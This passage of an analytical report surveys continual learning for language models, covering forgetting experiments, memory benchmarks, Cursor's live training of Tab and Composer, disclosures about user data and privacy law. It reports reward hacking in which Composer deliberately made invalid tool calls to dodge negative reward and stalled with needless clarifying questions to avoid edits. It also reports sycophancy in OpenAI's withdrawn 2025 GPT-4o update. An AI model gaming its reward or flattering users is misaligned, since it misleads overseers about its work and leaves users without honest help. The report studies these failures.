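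Updating every slot that a new fact touches still caused forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore borrowed a formula from search engines. If $c(i)$ is the number of times a new batch of text uses slot $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of batches that use it among 1,000 batches of ordinary web text, the slot's score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{1001}{n_i+1}$$

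A slot that accounts for 5% of the look-ups but appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches scores 0, while one that accounts for 1% but appears in only nine of those batches scores 0.046 (using natural logarithms). Training then changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

With this method, the model's score on the other factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change all the weights and 71% with LoRA, the most common kind of small add-on weights. The model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memory layers to already pretrained models and again finds fast learning with little forgetting.

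These are some of the best results on forgetting, but they mostly concern facts. A fact such as the new name of a charting function could plausibly fit in a few slots, but a notes file can already store it. It is much less clear that a better way of planning a software project would fit in a few slots.

### Networks that change while they read

*Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a network whose parts update at different speeds. Some blocks change after every short stretch of text to adapt quickly, while others change rarely and retain longer-lasting knowledge. The design, called Hope, builds on the fast memory module from Titans. The researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights to this design by training them on a further 15 billion tokens. On three tests of learning new categories of text, such as 77 kinds of customer request to a bank, Hope did better than both EWC and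 an ordinary Llama that kept all the examples in its context.

Forgetting showed more clearly in a test where the models read material on two languages they barely knew, Manchu and Kalamang, and translated from both into English. The ordinary Llama did well when it studied only one language, but when it studied both in sequence, its scores fell to about what they were without the material. A version of Hope with three extra update speeds studied both and nearly matched Llama's single-language scores. So models can forget what they read in context as well as what is stored in their weights, at least at this size.

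Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, go further and train the model on whatever it is reading. It works through a document in blocks of about 1,000 tokens:

1. The model predicts each token of the block from the ones before it, with a direct view of only the last 8,000 tokens.
2. The errors produce one training step, which changes some of the layers in the last quarter of the network.
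3. The model reads the next block with the changed weights, which now hold a compressed version of what came earlier.

Each layer that changes has a frozen layer beside it, which protects what the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining also has to run the whole update procedure on each document and adjust the starting weights so that the later updates help. In a toy version without this preparation, training on the text helped only slightly.

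Using the method, a model with 3 billion weights predicted the text of books slightly better than a standard model that could look back at everything, and it processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast. But the method compresses what the model reads, which loses details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a 128,000-token text, the standard model found it 99% of the time and the new one 6%. For a long random identifier, the figures were 64% and 3%. A model would need this kind of recall to remember the exact name of a charting function that the programmer supplied.

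Pretraining, which mostly used texts of 8,000 tokens, was also 3.4 times slower at that length. The weight changes last for only one text, because the model starts the next one from its original weights. The method would count as continual learning only if someone stored the changed weights and loaded them for the next session.

### Frozen weights with a good memory

The simplest form of memory with frozen weights is to put the whole history into the model's context. If the history gets too long, the agent can write notes, or a separate program can store extracts and retrieve the relevant ones. Agents can also write skill files, which are reusable instructions for a type of task. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests skill files with five series of 100 tasks, and the agent may add or revise a skill after each task.

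*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems with leading models from the spring of 2026. The benchmark has six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker, each with a hidden pattern that a model can't know beforehand. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It scores higher if it uses fewer queries. Halfway through, the database's structure changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

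A strong model could do well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run every system twice, once with its history and once starting fresh on each question. If $r_{\text{hist}}$ and $r_{\text{fresh}}$ are the average rewards and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g=\frac{r_{\text{hist}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

The best system achieved a gain of about 25%, which is the gain of a system that scores 0.20 fresh and 0.40 with its history, out of a possible 1.

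| Model | Type of memory | Gain (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which condenses long histories | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes written by the model | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves stored extracts | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
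| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes written by the model | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did beat notes and playbooks, but Mem0 tied with it on the same model. More importantly, agents left much unlearned with every method. In the database task, they often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. On the software, poker and epidemiology tasks, even the top system gained almost nothing from experience.

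The benchmark has at most 90 steps in a series and didn't include any method that changes weights. But it does compare an assistant with its memory to the same assistant without it, which is the kind of comparison the fourth claim about 2028 requires. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work, with 120 series of five linked assignments from 89 professions, written by more than 50 industry experts. But its 19 applications are imitations, so it still doesn't test a month of real work.

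### Notes and weight updates in the same tests

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared both approaches directly by applying eight methods to one model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off. Two methods only rewrote the prompt, which makes them a form of notes. Four changed all the weights, two by supervised training and two by RL. The other two compressed text into small adapters or temporary weight changes. The paper tested the methods on three kinds of change in the world.

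The first was a sequence of three unrelated subjects (tool use, finance and biology) with 500 training examples each. GEPA, a method that evolves the prompt, improved the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only self-distillation (SDFT), which here pulls the model towards its previous version as it learns, ended at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

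The second was a set of facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. Here the same caution was a handicap. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the right answer. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because blending new facts with old beliefs damaged both. GEPA did best on the changed facts, ending at 0.24, but its score on unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Ordinary RL was the only full weight update that improved on the changed facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones, and its average gain was just 1.6 points.

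Even the best score, 0.24, is poor. None of the eight methods could look up the current article, as a deployed assistant with a search tool would. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether any of them handles changed facts better than retrieval, the alternative they need to outperform.

The third test was to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, with training on each year from 2015 to 2020. RL got worse because the useful signal is weak and, with noisy rewards, it often reinforced the wrong answer. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to 62%. The 62% may be misleading, because few later years remain by the end of the series, and a model that mostly predicts "up" will score well in a good year for shares.

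A further experiment used chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised training raised the 8-billion-weight model's success from 0% to 40.0%, but that model was imitating a stronger agent's successful sessions, so its gain is more evidence for the value of good demonstrations than for learning from one's own experience. On ten-step chains, both models failed almost every time.

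The researchers conclude that prompts alone aren't enough in most settings. That seems right for an 8-billion-weight model, but such a model writes poor notes and is easily misled by them. A frontier model writes better notes and is harder to mislead, so the result could well be different. The finding that no single setting is best for everything probably does apply to frontier models, because a method that resists change protects outdated facts along with old skills.

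### From small models to frontier models

The two approaches have been tested on very different models. Asawa and colleagues tested memory with frozen weights on models that were then at or near the frontier. The published experiments on forgetting described here used models with at most 14 billion weights, and the memory-slot and read-and-train results come from models with 1.3 and 3 billion.

Larger models may forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger size and more pretraining both reduced forgetting, and a bigger network has more room to store a new skill without disturbing an old one. But they say nobody knows whether the link they report between divergence and forgetting holds at frontier scale. A frontier model also has many more abilities to lose, and a fixed set of benchmarks can miss the loss of a rare one.

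Frontier companies can evidently limit some forgetting already, since they train each model in several stages and the final model can still do what the earlier stages taught. But these stages are a handful of large updates, with thorough tests at the end and time to go back and fix problems. Their success is weak evidence about thousands of small updates in a row, or about a separate update for each user.

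### The cost of personal weights

Separate weights for each user also cost more to run. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Companies process many users' requests in a batch so that the chip can read each weight once for all of them. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With 100 users in a batch, one pass over those 16 gigabytes produces 100 tokens, one for each user. If every user had a separate full copy, producing those tokens would require reading 1,600 gigabytes.

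LoRA avoids most of this cost. It freezes each large table of weights $W$ and adds the product of two thin ones, $A$ and $B$, so that an input $x$ produces

$$Wx+BAx$$

The chip can compute $Wx$ for the whole batch together and compute only the small second term separately for each user. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a width of 16, $A$ and $B$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Adding such a pair to each of the main tables of the Llama model takes about 42 million weights, or 84 megabytes, per user. For 100 users the chip then reads about 24 gigabytes, compared with 16 if there were no personal weights and 1,600 if each user had a full copy of the model.

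Training a model while it reads takes more memory. Tandon and colleagues' method changes 88 million of a model's 760 million weights. At two bytes per weight, storing a separate copy of the changed weights for each of 100 users would take 17.6 gigabytes, compared with only 1.5 gigabytes for the shared model.

Notes also take up memory while the model runs. The model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, and in this Llama model they take up about 131 kilobytes per token. A 2,000-token note therefore occupies 262 megabytes during a session, three times as much as the add-on, and a 128,000-token context takes about 17 gigabytes, more than the model itself. Newer designs shrink these results, and colleagues who share a long document can share its stored results. Still, the memory needed to run the model is not a strong argument against small add-ons.

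Training a LoRA add-on on a text takes about three times as much computing as reading the text once, and the company has to do it separately for every user. LoRA also doesn't prevent forgetting, as the 71% loss in Lin and colleagues' experiment shows. But the shared weights stay as they were, so a bad update harms only one user's assistant, and the company can undo it by deleting the add-on.

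## Products that already train on live use

Cursor trains two models on live use by paying customers. Tab is an autocomplete model, and Composer is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Both specialise in coding, so neither counts towards the claim that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google will adopt a rapid retraining loop by the end of 2028. They are still the best evidence of how such a loop works, because Cursor's engineers have described the rewards, the results and some of the mistakes.

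### Cursor Tab

Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts what they will do next. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, about 150 times as many as Tencent Cloud's CodeBuddy.

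Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and even a perfect programmer couldn't always guess what somebody else is about to type. The model therefore has to learn when to suggest nothing. In 2022 GitHub Copilot handled this with a separate small model, which looked at 11 things, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers changed Tab itself. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

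$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether Tab could jump to another place in the code.

Training follows the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the weights $\theta$ so that the average reward $J$ rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

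Here $s$ is the state of the code, $a$ is Tab's action, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability Tab gave that action, and $R$ is the reward. Training on an accepted suggestion changes the weights to make similar suggestions more likely, and training on a rejected one makes them less likely. Making no suggestion has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights directly. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so when training makes rejected suggestions less likely, making no suggestion becomes more likely.

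The formula holds only for on-policy data, so after each update the engineers have to release the new version and wait for users to react to it. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives

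$$0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$$

For the same number of requests, then, programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before but rejected fewer. If the old acceptance rate was 30% (a guess), rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions that the old model would have made. The clearest thing Tab learned from its users was when not to make a suggestion. Either training removed almost no suggestions that people wanted, or better suggestions made up for the ones it removed.

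### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer works on a request for much longer than Tab does. It can read files, run commands and edit large parts of a codebase before it replies. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle with four steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training uses the rewards to calculate a change to all the model's weights.
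3. The new checkpoint goes through Cursor's own tests, which include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the coding sessions of the company's engineers.
4. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. The new checkpoints go to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for a response.

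The biggest of these gains is also the one that least needs real users, since a developer can reward speed in a simulator. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty for doing this. If $x$ measures the effort that goes into a task, such as tokens, tool calls and turns, the model loses

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=\tfrac12$, for example, the first five units of effort cost 2.9, while five more after the first hundred cost only 0.5. The model learns to be quick on easy requests without giving up early on hard ones. Persistent edits and fewer complaints are much harder to get from a simulator, and on those the gains were 2% to 3%. The test also didn't compare live training with the same amount of extra practice in simulators, so the gains show that the loop works, but not that it was the best use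 of the computing.

### How many sessions a small gain requires

A gain of 2.28% is easy to miss in noisy data. Suppose that half of all edits persist without live training, so the gain takes the share from 50% to 51.14%. The standard formula for the number of sessions needed in each group, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.4999}{0.0114^2}\approx30{,}200$$

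The two groups together need about 60,000 sessions, or about 15,000 if Cursor's figure means percentage points. The actual requirement is higher because sessions from the same person tend to resemble each other.

Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, smaller gains need far more data to detect. If the improvement had built up over ten equal updates, testing one of them would take about 3 million sessions per group. A company with 1,000 sessions a day could test the full improvement in two months, but testing a single update would take more than 16 years.

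Even Cursor probably can't test each update this way. If a session uses 100,000 tokens, which is a guess, a billion tokens cover 10,000 sessions. A cycle that collects a few billion tokens therefore has roughly enough data to detect the whole gain, but far too little to detect a tenth of it. The tests in the third step can catch a checkpoint that has become clearly worse, but the engineers need many cycles to find out whether five hours of training helps users.

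OpenAI would have enough users to run a rapid loop, whether or not it does. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day, so 6 million arrive in under four minutes, though only a fraction would carry a usable verdict.

### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

Composer found two ways to earn reward that its designers hadn't intended. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or work in the terminal. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, because such examples seemed useless for training. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

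The same mechanism teaches Tab to stay silent. Suppose that success scores +1 and failure −1, and that Composer succeeds at a type of task 20% of the time. An honest attempt then earns −0.6 on average, so training makes honest attempts less likely. Training doesn't directly change the probability of a broken call, but that probability rises as the others fall. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which made an honest attempt the better choice.

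In the second, subtler hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking another question worse than making the edit. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. The engineers noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

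Giving a score of zero for doing nothing was the intended solution in Tab but a bug in Composer. This is because a programmer who gets no autocomplete suggestion can keep typing, but one who asks for a new feature and gets a question back still doesn't have the feature.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live loops make reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. Every part of the product, from data collection to the reward calculation, can be exploited. But while a model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score, real users who need their work done will object, so each hack becomes a bug report. This argument is fair for broken tool calls but less convincing for clarifying questions, which are individually reasonable and were noticed through a chart of editing rates rather than user objections. It also assumes that users dislike the hack, which they may not, as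 with the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025.

### Simulators still do most of the training

Composer gained most of its ability from training without users. Jackson and colleagues call simulated coding environments the primary way to train such models and say this "has worked very well". The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with about a trillion weights, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then ran RL on a large set of programming tasks in environments that imitate real Cursor sessions. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 the same way, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

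The model also picked up odd habits in simulated practice. At one point it began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. The engineers added rewards to correct these habits, much as they did when training on live use.

Cursor also learns from real use what to simulate and test. CursorBench tasks require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and their descriptions have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055. Real programmers therefore ask for larger changes than those benchmarks require, and they describe them more briefly. A company can learn this from its logs once and then build thousands of tasks with short, vague descriptions.

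The live loop may have to slow down as agents take on longer work. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect that they will eventually check in only every few hours or less often. Their responses would be fewer but more informative, because they would be judging finished work. A ten-hour task can't supply a reward to a five-hour cycle, and by the time it ends, Cursor may have replaced the checkpoint that started it. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which seems a better fit for live data, since no public dataset contains one company's habits.

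### From Cursor to Grok

Cursor's data has since reached a much larger developer. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it, as WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports. It chose to buy, and the deal closed on 14 August, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). The deal gave Musk's AI business, which had few corporate customers, a product with a large following among professional programmers. Cursor gained computing power, and told customers that it would have access to the largest fleet of AI chips in the world, as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

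The two companies were training models together before the sale closed. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering how programmers work with agents and how agents work with codebases and tools. Even 2 trillion tokens would be 20 times as many as Olmo 3's midtraining stage used. Much of the Cursor data must be code that agents read and text that models wrote, so users' own words are probably a small part.

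SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, states in a footnote that Grok 4.6 "received supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" to improve its coding and its work as an agent. SpaceXAI put a nearly identical footnote in its earlier card for Grok 4.5.

Based on the published evidence, this is release-cycle retraining. The newest data in Grok 4.6's supplemental training dates from June, at least six weeks before the release, and the test results come from a final checkpoint. The supplemental stage came after pretraining and before the final rounds of training, so the model probably learned to predict the recorded sessions as text instead of receiving rewards from users' reactions. In the later stages, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, Grok 4.5 wrote the worked examples, other models filtered them, and the RL tasks ran in practice environments. The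 sessions used to train Grok 4.5 also can't have been on-policy. They took place before anyone could use that model, so they recorded other models' mistakes.

However, one phrase in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for Grok 4.6, suggests that the model may keep training after release. The entry for the latest data gives June 2026 and adds that the model is "continuously refined on new data after this date". SpaceXAI doesn't explain how often this happens or whether the new data comes from users, and the phrase could simply refer to later releases. Cursor has the software for a live loop and offers Grok 4.6 to all its users, so using that loop to train Grok 4.6 would be an obvious step. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* again describes ordinary release training, with a larger base model and a longer RL run weighted towards problems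 that take many hours.

It is also hard to tell how much the Cursor data helped. Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench, the highest score in the comparison, but only 26.0% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of command-line work, where Claude Opus 5 scored 43.5%. This pattern is consistent with Cursor sessions mainly teaching a model to do well in Cursor, but it could also reflect a leak in the training data. Cursor disclosed that an old copy of its own codebase had accidentally gone into Grok 4.5's training, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed that data for future models, but Grok 4.6 started from Grok 4.5's weights, so it may have kept some of the advantage unless Cursor had already replaced the affected tasks. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had presented CursorBench as free of this problem because its tasks came from private sessions, but that protection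 disappears once a company trains on private sessions too.

### What the largest companies disclose

In its footnote, SpaceXAI reports what it did with user data. Most other statements about user data only cover what a company may do. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that they "may" use people's chats, which doesn't show how many they have trained on, if any. The yes-or-no answers on the EU's form are more useful.

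Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark reports training on users' interactions with the model and with other services, including Facebook and Instagram. SpaceXAI also reports training on both kinds of data. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family in a single form. It states that Google uses data such as chats with its Gemini apps to train AI models, but does not specify which models.

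Microsoft gives the clearest denial, stating in its *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* that "User interaction data from the model itself is not used". Like OpenAI's "No" for GPT-6 Astra, this does not rule out the use of data from older products. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card* lists public code, technical documents and synthetic tasks as the priorities for MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model built on MAI-Thinking-1.

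Microsoft tracks how people use MAI-Code-1-Flash, which came out in June. The company's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that programmers accept the model's code about 10% more often than code from two small rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic, and were 6% to 11% more likely to come back on several days. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) dates the model's successor to 11 August. A company that uses acceptance rates to decide what to release lets users influence its models without training on their sessions. This way of learning from deployment is slow and crude, but it avoids most of the privacy problems.

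Published measurements of what training on user data did to a model are much rarer than permission to use it.

| Company | User data it discloses | Published evidence of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Reactions to Tab and Composer | Acceptance rates for Tab; A/B test for Composer |
| SpaceXAI | Grok chats and Cursor sessions | Benchmarks that can't isolate the user data |
| Meta | Chats, Facebook and Instagram | The experiment with hearts, on Llama 3 |
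| OpenAI | Individuals' use of ChatGPT and Codex | The withdrawn update of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions, employees' use | None in its training summary |
| Google | Chats with Gemini apps | None in its training summary |
| Microsoft | None from MAI-Thinking-1 itself | Acceptance rates, but as a measure of quality |

The summaries are often poor. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades 64 of the 80 summaries it has found, and gives those for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. It also lists 46 models whose summaries it couldn't find, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The EU has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, so the summaries may improve.

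### Contracts, retention and privacy law

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google reserves the right to train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, which they can do in the Gemini activity settings, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms.

Anthropic stores a Claude user's data for five years unless the user opts out, Field reports in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. That is far longer than a model would need to learn from chats as they happen, but it suits a company that wants to reuse the same conversations for each new release. Anthropic automatically separates permitted chats from the user's ID before using them, according to its *How do you use personal data in model training*. This protects users, although a chat can still contain a name or an address. It would also make it harder to link advice to its results three months later,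 which is the kind of feedback Silver and Sutton most want.

Business customers get stricter terms. MPG ONE's *Does Anthropic train on your data* reports that Anthropic doesn't train on data from its API without express permission. Other companies' software uses Claude through this API. OpenAI's statement about ChatGPT and Codex likewise refers to individual users. Cursor has a privacy mode that excludes a customer's code from training. These promises keep some of the most valuable records out of training, because developers find it hard to simulate long professional tasks with real consequences.

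AI companies can store business data without training on it. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days to detect misuse, overriding earlier agreements to keep nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that Anthropic doesn't train on this data and logs any human access. Customers still objected. In September Anthropic released its next models with a system meant to give customers the same privacy as keeping nothing, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. If businesses resist 30 days of storage for security, they are unlikely to let their sessions train a shared model, at least without a large discount or a private copy of the model.

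Privacy law adds limits that a contract can't waive. ConductAtlas cites two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for processing personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. Article 5 bars a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Someone who uploads a medical letter to have it explained hasn't obviously agreed to help train the next model. California also restricts secondary uses of sensitive information.

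People in the EU can object to some uses of their data and ask companies to delete it. A company can easily delete a stored chat, but it can't easily remove the chat's influence from a model's weights. With release-cycle retraining, users often have weeks to change their minds before training starts, and the company has the same time to filter out personal details. A loop like Composer's uses the data within hours, so it depends more on getting consent and filtering right the first time.

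The records are also becoming more sensitive as assistants do more. The Gemini privacy notice that Google (2026) updated on 26 October lists screen content, the names of smart-home devices, and browser cookies that contain login information. An agent needs some of this to book a flight, and a record of what happened on the screen is far better evidence of success than a user's thanks. Google asks people not to submit confidential information that they wouldn't want it to review or use, but that is hard to do once an agent is reading their email.

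Opt-outs also don't cover everyone in the data. Under a December 2025 change to Facebook's policy, Meta can record what other people tell its AI about a user, including messages they share with it (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*).

### Recommendation systems and robots

Systems that choose posts, products and advertisements have learned from clicks and purchases for many years, which suggests that continuous learning from live use is practical at very large scale. Naidu reports that Facebook now also uses people's prompts to Meta's AI, the AI's responses and users' feedback to personalise content and advertising. A conversation with the AI can therefore change what someone sees on Facebook even if no language model trains on it.

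Tab closely resembles these systems. It makes small predictions, gets feedback within seconds, and loses little when it is wrong. Many recommendation systems also keep a separate set of numbers for each user and each item, so learning that one person dislikes a film barely affects anything else. A general-purpose assistant has to write the answer as well as choose it, may not get feedback for days, and stores most of its knowledge in shared weights. The success of recommendation systems is therefore good evidence that live training can work for autocomplete, but much weaker evidence that it can work for Claude or ChatGPT.

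The case for learning from live use is stronger for robots, because their simulators are worse. Jackson and colleagues observe that a faithful simulation is much easier to build for coding than for robotics. A copied code repository behaves like the original, but a simulated cardboard box may not bend or slip as a real one does. A robot can also often check its own work with a camera, for example by looking at whether a box has closed.

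Robots collect live data more slowly than software does. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each packed 500 boxes a day would make half a million attempts a day, while Tab gets 800 times as many requests. Some of the robots' failures would also break things. Robots therefore need a lot of simulated practice before deployment, even though they have more left to learn when they start.

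## Cases where user feedback taught the wrong behaviour

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them even when that goes against the facts or the users' own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

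OpenAI's update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, each of which had looked good on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the RL stage, which already had rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably contributed to the flattery, but nobody outside the company can say how much, because OpenAI's accounts don't compare the update with a version trained without the new reward.

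OpenAI's usual tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the tests that decided a release measured it, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite its testers' unease.

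The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each chat, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A retraining loop as fast as Composer's could have made about 14 more updates between Friday and Monday.

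ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. It did not give up on ratings, which it still described as often useful.

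### Microsoft's Tay

Tay is a much older and more famous case, but it provides little evidence about the effects of training on user messages. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016, said that it would get smarter through conversation, and took it down within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts simply repeated what users had told Tay to say. Other offensive posts came without such a command, but Microsoft has never published a full technical account, so it isn't known whether those came from changed weights, stored phrases or material that was in the system from the start. Tay does show that people will attack a public chatbot within hours.

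### How training enlarges a small preference

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it, and a return visit shows that they still use the product, but neither measures whether the answer helped them. A small difference between what users rate highly and what helps them may become a large one in a model trained on those ratings.

Suppose that people show a model their business plans, and that one plan has a serious flaw. The model is equally likely to praise the plan or to point out the flaw, and when people compare the two answers, praise wins 55% of the time. Developers usually turn such comparisons into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of winning:

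$$r_{\text{praise}}-r_{\text{honest}}=\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx0.20$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when a developer trains a model on a reward like this. If training finds the best trade-off between that reward and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the new probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

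$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. In the example, the odds of praise become $(0.55/0.45)^\beta$. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model would win against the starting one.

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Answers that praise the plan | Comparisons won |
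|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 88% | 51.9% |
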